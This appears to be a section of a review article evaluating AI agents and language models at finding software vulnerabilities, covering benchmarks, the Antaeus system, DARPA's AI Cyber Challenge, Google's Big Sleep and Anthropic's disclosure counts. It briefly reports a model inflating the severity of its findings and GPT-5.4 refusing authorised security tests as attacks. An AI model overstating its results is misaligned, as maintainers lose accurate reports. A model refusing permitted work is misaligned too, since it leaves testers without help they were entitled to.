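The differences among the top four are within the margin of error. A developer who reads only the first item in each report would learn of about half the flaws, even with the best models. (The second results column gives ranges because the judge's notes don't always identify the finding it accepted.)

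Models improve quickly from one version to the next. With the same tools and settings, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. The localization benchmark and VulnGym were both run on older models, such as GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, so their low scores may be out of date.

Newer models probably don't fully explain the higher scores on SecPRBench. Its changes touch at most 30 files and nearly always include a file that contains the flaw. In the localization benchmark, the average score over all models fell from 0.598 for repositories under 100 kilobytes to 0.058 for those over 10 megabytes. That benchmark's limit of 15 commands also matters, since about a third of failed attempts used nearly all of them without giving an answer. SecPRBench allowed an hour per review. Agents allowed more commands might do better on the localization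 tasks, but Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test this.

### The right file but the wrong flaw

In 68% of the reviews that missed the flaw, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. One example is a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data. After the change, a request could keep pointing to memory that the program had already released. All eight agents reported something in the right file. Four of them said that the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake. A developer who believed them might add code to release the memory and leave the outdated pointer in place.

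If any report on the right file had counted as a success, the eight models would have averaged about 88% instead of 63%. The stricter figure better shows whether an agent understands the flaw, but the looser one has some value because a maintainer who looks closely at the right lines may notice the real problem.

Agents also have difficulty with long paths through a program from an attacker's entry point to a dangerous operation. Ji and colleagues analysed 347 failures on their hardest advisories. In 27% of them, the agent had found neither the file containing the entry point nor the file containing the dangerous operation. In another 30%, it had found at least one of these files but no correct line. Agents that were given one end of the path still usually failed to find the other. The best agent in each test located 30% of the dangerous operations when given the entry point and 19% of the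 entry points when given the dangerous operation.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in code review. The agents found about 70% of the flaws whose cause lay in one file, but under 40% of those spread over five or more files. They also found nearly three quarters of the memory errors but only about half of the logic errors, such as a missing permission check. Combining models helped, but all eight together still missed 23 of the 265 flaws.

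### Choosing what the model reads

Logic errors are hard to find partly because the faulty code can look normal. For example, libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines, has a function that changes how long the library waits for a reply from a virtual machine. The function should refuse clients that have only read access, but the check is missing. Every line in the function is correct, and the omission is visible only to someone who knows that similar functions in libvirt have this check.

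Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, built a system that organises the code for the model before asking it about such flaws:

1. It filters the repository by keywords. A language model then ranks the remaining functions by their names and the functions they call.
2. A language model writes a summary of the whole project, including who uses the program, what it protects and where outside requests arrive.
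3. For each selected function, the model receives the summary, the function's code, and the code and definitions it directly uses.
4. The model lists the sensitive operations in the function, the conditions that would make each one safe, and whether the code meets them.
5. The system drops a complaint if the model has raised it about many similar operations in the same project, since it then probably reflects a convention and not a mistake.

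Armillotta and colleagues tested the systems on 35 C and C++ repositories, each with one known flaw involving either access control or the exposure of sensitive information. The ranking reduced about 187,000 candidate functions to 6,112 and kept every function with a known flaw. They ran every system three times and counted a flaw as found if any run explained it. The table also gives averages per run, calculated from their results for each repository.

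| System | Found in any of three runs | Found per run | False alarms per run | False alarms per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 | 100 |
| Opus 4.7 agent with the ranked list | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 | 167 |
| Opus 4.7 agent alone | 5 | 2.3 | 410 | 176 |
| Opus 4.8 agent alone | 7 | 4.0 | 240 | 60 |
| Opus 4.7, one function at a time | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 | 274 |

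With the ranked list alone, the Opus 4.7 agent found 13 flaws instead of five, so much of its difficulty had been deciding where to look. The full Antaeus system found 20. It found 13 when the team withheld the directly related code and 11 without the project summary. With GPT-5.4 instead of Opus 4.7, the full system found 14, while an agent using GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's Codex tool found none.

Comparing 20 with 13 understates the advantage of Antaeus, because the agent with the ranked list was much less consistent. On average, a flaw that Antaeus found at least once turned up in 87% of its runs, compared with 49% for the agent. A single run should find about 17 flaws with Antaeus and six with the agent.

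Armillotta and colleagues report 87 false alarms per flaw found for Antaeus and 82 for the Opus 4.7 agent alone. But these ratios divide the false alarms in an average run by the flaws found across all three runs combined, which favours the less consistent system. Counted per run, the ratios are 100 for Antaeus and 176 for the agent alone.

At a hundred false alarms per flaw, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm needs more than eight hours to find one real flaw. The last step of Antaeus removed a quarter of the false alarms without losing a known flaw, but about 50 per repository remained. The newer Opus 4.8 agent raised far fewer false alarms but found only four flaws per run. The price of the model is less of an obstacle, at roughly $15 per repository for Antaeus and $8 for the Opus 4.7 agent.

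More code doesn't help every model. When Lira and colleagues added callers and called functions to the prompts, only three of the 12 comparisons showed a clear difference, and all three favoured the shorter input. GPT-5 Mini, for example, flagged 88% of the vulnerable functions without the callers and 77% with them. The extra code roughly doubled the length of the C prompts. Unlike an agent, these models couldn't choose what to read. Antaeus gave a stronger model selected code and a summary, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

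Tools designed for security work can raise or lower the share of flaws a model finds. On SecPRBench, OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's share by 8.3 percentage points, mainly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's share by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, but it cost about ten times as much and produced more findings to read. Neither comparison measured how many of the extra or missing findings were false, so they don't show which tool is more useful.

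### A company's case for specialised models

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argue that general models are badly prepared for security work and that the field needs specialised ones. They work for SuperIntel, which develops such models, and their comparison includes two of them.

Part of their test is function-level classification on 150 samples, which doesn't measure how well a model searches a repository. SuperIntel's defensive model wrongly flagged seven of the 72 harmless functions (9.7%), while the six general models flagged 15% to 46%. The best general model flagged about 11, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap to the weaker models is too large to be easily explained by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, flagged 31.

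For the other part, the company built five web applications containing 118 known flaws. The agents attacked the running applications without seeing the source code. General models found 4% to 8% of the flaws on their own and 10% to 19% with security tools. Agents that followed a fixed testing procedure reportedly detected over 50% per type of flaw. Because this figure is per type and the others are shares of all 118 flaws, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

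The procedure also worked with Claude and Gemini models. Like the results for Antaeus, this supports organising an agent's work more than training a specialised model. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs because it misidentified the authorised test as an attack, a practical problem that may not be visible in scores.

The localization benchmark gives somewhat better evidence that specialised training helps. Antares-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to locate flaws, scored 0.223, almost as high as GPT-5.5. However, it still named files in nearly every repository after the flaw had been repaired.

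### Whether the models remember the flaws

All these benchmarks use published flaws, so a model's training data may include the advisory or the repaired code. Withholding the version history and web access during a test doesn't remove that knowledge. Researchers can look for its effect by comparing a model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ends.

Armillotta and colleagues included seven flaws disclosed after the training data of all their models ended. Antaeus found four of these seven and 16 of the 28 older flaws, or 57% of each group. In a similar comparison by Yang and colleagues, four of five models did several points worse on flaws fixed after their training data ended and one did slightly better, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Remembering flaws from training data therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the successes, although these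 samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Three ways to score a finding

**Matching a known location.** A program can compare the agent's answer with the location of the recorded flaw. This is cheap and gives the same result every time, but the recorded location may be too wide or too narrow. The localization benchmark treats every source file that a fix changed as vulnerable, which is the old labelling rule for functions applied to files. Suppose the flaw is in one file and the fix also adapts others, so that it changes $n$ files in all. An agent that names only the flawed file has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/n$, so its score is

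$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{1}{n}}{1 + \frac{1}{n}} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

A sensible answer scores 0.5 on a task with three files, the median in this benchmark, and 0.18 on a task with ten. This scoring effect can't explain most of the low results, however, because GPT-5.5 named only wrong files in 48% of the tasks.

VulnGym has a narrower rule, which requires both ends of the reported path to lie within five lines of the reference. A missing permission check doesn't correspond to any particular line, so an agent could describe the omission correctly and still be marked wrong for pointing to a reasonable place six lines away.

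Under location matching, an agent also scores zero if it finds a real flaw that isn't in the records. A large repository can easily contain several flaws of a broad type such as "improper input validation". Priyanshu and colleagues also tested every agent on the repaired repository, where the correct response was to name no file, so a real but unlisted flaw counted as a false alarm.

The table compares how often some of the models named at least one file before and after the repair. The figures come from the published failure and false-alarm rates.

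| Model | File F1 | Named files before the repair | Named files after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, two settings | 0.22–0.23 | 84% | 72–81% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 98% | 97% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 71% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 73% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.091 | 30% | 25% |

Most of these models flagged files almost as often after the repair as before it, much as language models do in paired tests on single functions. Some of the alarms may be real flaws that weren't listed, but nobody has checked how many. GLM-5.2 changed its behaviour most, but this result may overstate its ability to recognise repaired code, because a run that crashed or used up its commands on the repaired version counted as correct.

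A language model used to judge an agent's answers can recognise a correct explanation even if the agent points to a different line from the expected one. For SecPRBench, the judge first writes down three to six conditions that distinguish the known flaw from similar ones. It then compares the agent's findings with these conditions and checks that the flaw is still in the code. The judge may accept a plausible but wrong explanation, or favour answers that resemble its own.

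The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models under test. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, Opus 5.5's result changed on only seven of 265 cases, three in one direction and four in the other. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings. Humans checked 25 of the disagreements and sided with Opus 5.5 in 21. They also checked 25 verdicts on which the judges agreed, and confirmed them all. These results suggest that Opus 5.5 did not favour itself, but Anthropic made both judges, and they may share mistakes that a sample of 25 would miss.

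The judge never ruled that a repaired change still contained the flaw. This result says little about false alarms because it was almost certain: the judge had instructions to reject any finding about a fault no longer in the code. The number of findings is more informative. Grok 4.6 reported only 4% fewer findings after the repair, and Opus 5.5 reported 13% fewer. The remaining findings could be other real flaws or false alarms, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between them.

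In CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 tasks, an agent proves a flaw by supplying an input that triggers it. The input passes if it crashes the version of the program from before the flaw was fixed but not the fixed version. An agent with a wrong explanation of the flaw can pass only if its input happens to work anyway. But if the agent finds a different flaw that the fix didn't touch, its input crashes both versions and counts as a failure. The agent may also understand the flaw and still fail to build the program or reach the faulty code.

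Crashes are a poor test for logic errors. For example, when a flaw in libvirt lets a client with read-only access change a timeout, no memory error occurs, so a tool that watches for crashes misses it. Detecting such a flaw requires a specification of what the program should refuse, and many projects have none.

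## Reports from real use

AI systems have found many real flaws in widely used software, and maintainers with no stake in those systems have confirmed some of them. But most counts of these flaws come from the companies that build the models, and they seldom come with figures for missed flaws or discarded alarms. Small models trained to detect flaws have a weaker record. In a study of one in use, developers judged only 18% of the alerts they discussed to be useful.

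### A detector in the editor

For *Closing the Gap* (2024), Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 17 professional developers at Microsoft to try DeepVulGuard, a detector that works inside the code editor Visual Studio Code, on their own projects. A fine-tuned CodeBERT flags suspicious code, and GPT-4 then confirms or rejects each alert. CodeBERT was trained on over 1.3 million alerts from CodeQL, a rule-based analyser, so it had partly learned to imitate an older tool, as Harer and colleagues' network did.

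The team first tested DeepVulGuard on Python examples from SVEN, where it had a precision of 80% and a recall of 32%. They considered this good enough for a trial, because an earlier survey had found that most developers accept up to one false alarm in five. (The paper calls this a 20% false-positive rate, but it is a share of the alarms, not of the harmless code.)

Each developer then used the tool for about 28 minutes on security-critical parts of a project they knew well, and said aloud what they thought of the results. Together they scanned 1.7 million lines and got 170 alerts, or one per 10,000 lines. They gave direct feedback on 51 alerts from the full tool:

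- 18% were useful.
- 51% were false alarms because the tool lacked context.
- 31% were false alarms about harmless patterns, such as a constant string that the tool took for a password.

One of the false alarms concerned a C# function that sends the user to a web address. The tool warned that an attacker might choose the address, but the developer knew it came from an internal database. This is the same problem as with the unrepaired `save_name`, and it accounts for half of the alerts here.

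Steenhoek and colleagues give two explanations for the gap between 80% and 18%. Most participants worked in TypeScript or C#, which made up only 6% of the training data, and a reader can judge SVEN's examples without the surrounding program. A third is probably that flaws are much rarer in working projects than in a benchmark built from known flaws, which lowers precision.

The 18% figure is rough. It represents about nine alerts, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Only the developers judged the alerts, and nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit the code they called harmless. One participant agreed that a warning about a key file described a real vulnerability but dismissed it because an attacker who could read that file could also read plenty of other password files.

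About 30% of the participants said they had lost trust in the tool after repeated false alarms. Many also disliked having to start each scan by hand, and 14 of the 17 would have preferred it to run in the background or when they built or committed their code. Even so, 59% said they would keep using it, though people may be kinder about a tool when its makers interview them. The study couldn't measure how many flaws the tool missed in these projects.

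### DARPA's competition

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real C and Java projects and ran seven teams' systems on them for about 143 hours. Teams proved each find by submitting an input that triggered the flaw, so plausible but wrong explanations did not count.

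According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 22 flaws and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). DARPA describes the 43 repairs as 68% of the flaws "identified", but they are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the teams found.

The 54 is the combined total for all seven systems, and no single system matched it. For instance, the winning system failed every challenge in poi, a Java project with seven planted flaws.

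All seven systems ran fuzzers alongside their language models. To test how much fuzzers could do alone, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran a standard fuzzer on the same flaws, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per attempt. They counted a flaw as found if any of three attempts succeeded. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
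| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the fuzzer alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found by a team but not by the fuzzer | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A conventional fuzzer could find over half of the planted flaws, including two that every team missed. The comparison somewhat favours the fuzzer, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on entry points that lead to a planted flaw, while some of the contest's projects had around 50 entry points to choose from. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test repair instead.

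The 22 flaws in the third row are the best evidence in the contest for what language models add. Some of them need an input in a strict format, such as a valid spreadsheet file, which random changes to a file will hardly ever produce. Others lie behind an encoding step that a model can work out from the code. In 15 of the 22 cases the system was examining a recent change, so it knew roughly where to look. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of this gain, which seems right, although they didn't rerun the systems with the models switched off. (Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which belonged to the winning team.)

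Reliability mattered at least as much as cleverness in the AIxCC final. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have reached the top three if it had kept running. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000, of which less than a quarter ($82,000) went on language model queries.

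The contest also included a small test of whether systems could recognise false alarms. Teams received 13 warnings of the kind a static analyser produces, five of them false, and could say whether each was right. The best system judged ten correctly.

The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C, and wrote repairs for 11 of the Java flaws. The maintainers of one of the C projects had found and repaired one of these flaws in parallel, which is strong confirmation that it was real. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, perhaps because more reports had been checked by then. Both figures are minimums, since nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the 54 million lines of code contain.

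### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an agent built by Google's security team Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) announced the agent's first real find, an exploitable memory error in the database engine SQLite. The developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code had appeared in an official release.

A later find that drew more attention was CVE-2025-6965, another SQLite flaw. In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google says that only attackers knew of the flaw until Big Sleep discovered it. Outsiders can confirm from the public CVE entry that the flaw existed, but they have only Google's statement that attackers knew about it.

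Google then announced 20 more flaws, in programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the image tool ImageMagick. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* reports that the agent found and reproduced each flaw itself, and that a human expert reviewed the findings before Google passed them on. Google's *A summer of security* says that the company also keeps a public list of disclosed finds. This is good evidence that the agent can find flaws in heavily tested software. But the 20 flaws could be what remained of 25 candidates or of 2,000, and if there were 2,000, most of the expert's time would have been wasted.

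### Anthropic's counts

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the partners found over ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. It also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, but doesn't give their severity. These are Anthropic's summaries of other organisations' results, and outsiders can't check most of them yet.

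Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to follow, because Anthropic counts the findings at each stage. The May figures for reports and repairs come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a copy of the project's dashboard posted to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) has kept up to date.

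| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Valid, of those reviewed | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Nearly all the reviewers came from outside security firms that work with Anthropic, and they reproduced each problem before calling it valid. An error rate of 6% to 9% is very low compared with the hundred false alarms per flaw that Armillotta and colleagues measured for their system. But that system had a very different task, which was to find logic errors such as missing permission checks. The reviewers have also checked only a sixth of the candidates, and a smaller share of the rest will be valid if the most convincing ones were checked first.

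Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, states that a human researcher has generally confirmed a finding before the company reports it. By November, however, 63% of the reports had gone to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic says it skips this review when maintainers ask it to. According to the dashboard, reports sent without outside review may contain false positives.

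The model also exaggerates how serious its findings are. In May, the reviewers agreed with the model's rating of "high" or "critical" in 62% of the cases they examined. Almost five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

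Garrity also doubts the share of valid findings, because the ledger listed 202 repaired flaws but 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic because another 2,096 reports were still open, and rejecting a false report usually takes less time than repairing a real flaw. The 245 withdrawn findings are 9% of the ledger, close to the error rate Anthropic gives, although more may be withdrawn as maintainers work through the open reports.

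His other complaints are harder to dismiss. Eighteen of the flaws had already been repaired when Anthropic reported them, and the dashboard claimed 421 repairs at a time when the ledger showed 202. Some of that gap may be delay, since Anthropic holds back some details until a disclosure period has passed. (VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject as well.)

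The small number of repairs has attracted the most criticism. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had already answered part of this in its May update, explaining that maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Those 90 days have since passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 repairs counted as of November belonged to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have repaired fewer than 40% of those flaws in over five months.

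The other reports may still be correct. Anthropic may have overlooked some repairs, and it says several maintainers are short of time and some asked it to slow down. But maintainers may also leave a flaw alone for five months because they consider it unimportant. At least some of the flaws were clearly important. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, the model found a way to forge certificates, which would let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. That flaw has a CVE entry and has been repaired.

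### The view from curl

The people who receive reports of security flaws are better placed to judge them than the people who send them. The curl project paid a reward for such reports for years, but ended the programme in January 2026 because it was getting too many worthless reports written with AI, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He had also tried banning offenders, who could open a new account the next day, and shaming them in public, which helped a little.

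A false report can take a long time to disprove, and Stenberg has complained of the "serious mental toll" (LWN, *Stenberg*). Yet by then he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to a Swedish trade site quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026). He mainly blames people who submit whatever a model gives them in the hope of a reward.

By May, the reports reaching curl had improved greatly. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that three AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs. He considers such tools much better than any earlier code analyser. His testimony is strong because he has no product to sell and had been one of the best-known critics of AI-written reports.

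He was less impressed by Mythos. Someone with access to the model scanned curl for him and sent a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. They considered another an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

If nine in ten findings were valid in every project, a project with five findings would almost never have to reject four of them. curl may be unusual, because years of fuzzing and paid audits have removed its easier flaws. Its maintainers may also apply a stricter standard than a reviewer who checks only whether the problem can be reproduced. The auditors of Devign's labels disagreed in much the same way about which mistakes count as security flaws. The model did well at finding bugs, since the report described about twenty and Stenberg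 found barely any false alarms among them.

Even good reports take work for maintainers to handle. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and Stenberg (2026) writes that they felt relief within days and could return to features they had neglected. When the pause ended, he knew of no harm from it but said it was too early to be sure.

### Missed flaws and discarded alarms

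Nobody can calculate a false-negative rate outside a contest with planted flaws, but curl's later fixes allow a rough check. The Mythos scan of curl covered about 178,000 lines and produced one accepted vulnerability. One release fixed that vulnerability, the next fixed nine more, and Stenberg announced another 22 for the version planned for 14 October. He rated one of those 22 "high", a level curl had used only twice since 2021.

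He doesn't say how people found these 31 flaws or when the mistakes entered the code, so some may be newer than the scan. Unless most of them are newer, the scan missed far more flaws than it found. The scan was run only once, and a repeat with the same model might well have found others.

Of these cases, that scan also comes closest to testing a model without conventional tools. The systems in DARPA's final relied on fuzzers throughout, and Big Sleep reproduced the flaws it found by running the programs. According to the scan's methodology note, several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session checked every candidate against the source code, without any automatic static analyser. A person still directed the work, so the scan doesn't show how a model would do if someone just gave it the code and asked for flaws.

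The number of discarded alarms depends partly on how much proof a team demands. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, gives the example of an agent that claims it can inject its own commands into a website's database. The tester asks the agent for two web requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five, then sends both and measures the difference. A false claim will seldom pass, but a real flaw fails the test if the agent can't construct the requests. Stricter proof therefore means fewer false alarms and more missed flaws. A laboratory that reports 94% valid findings could have an accurate model or a strict filter, and only a count of the real flaws the filter rejected would show which.
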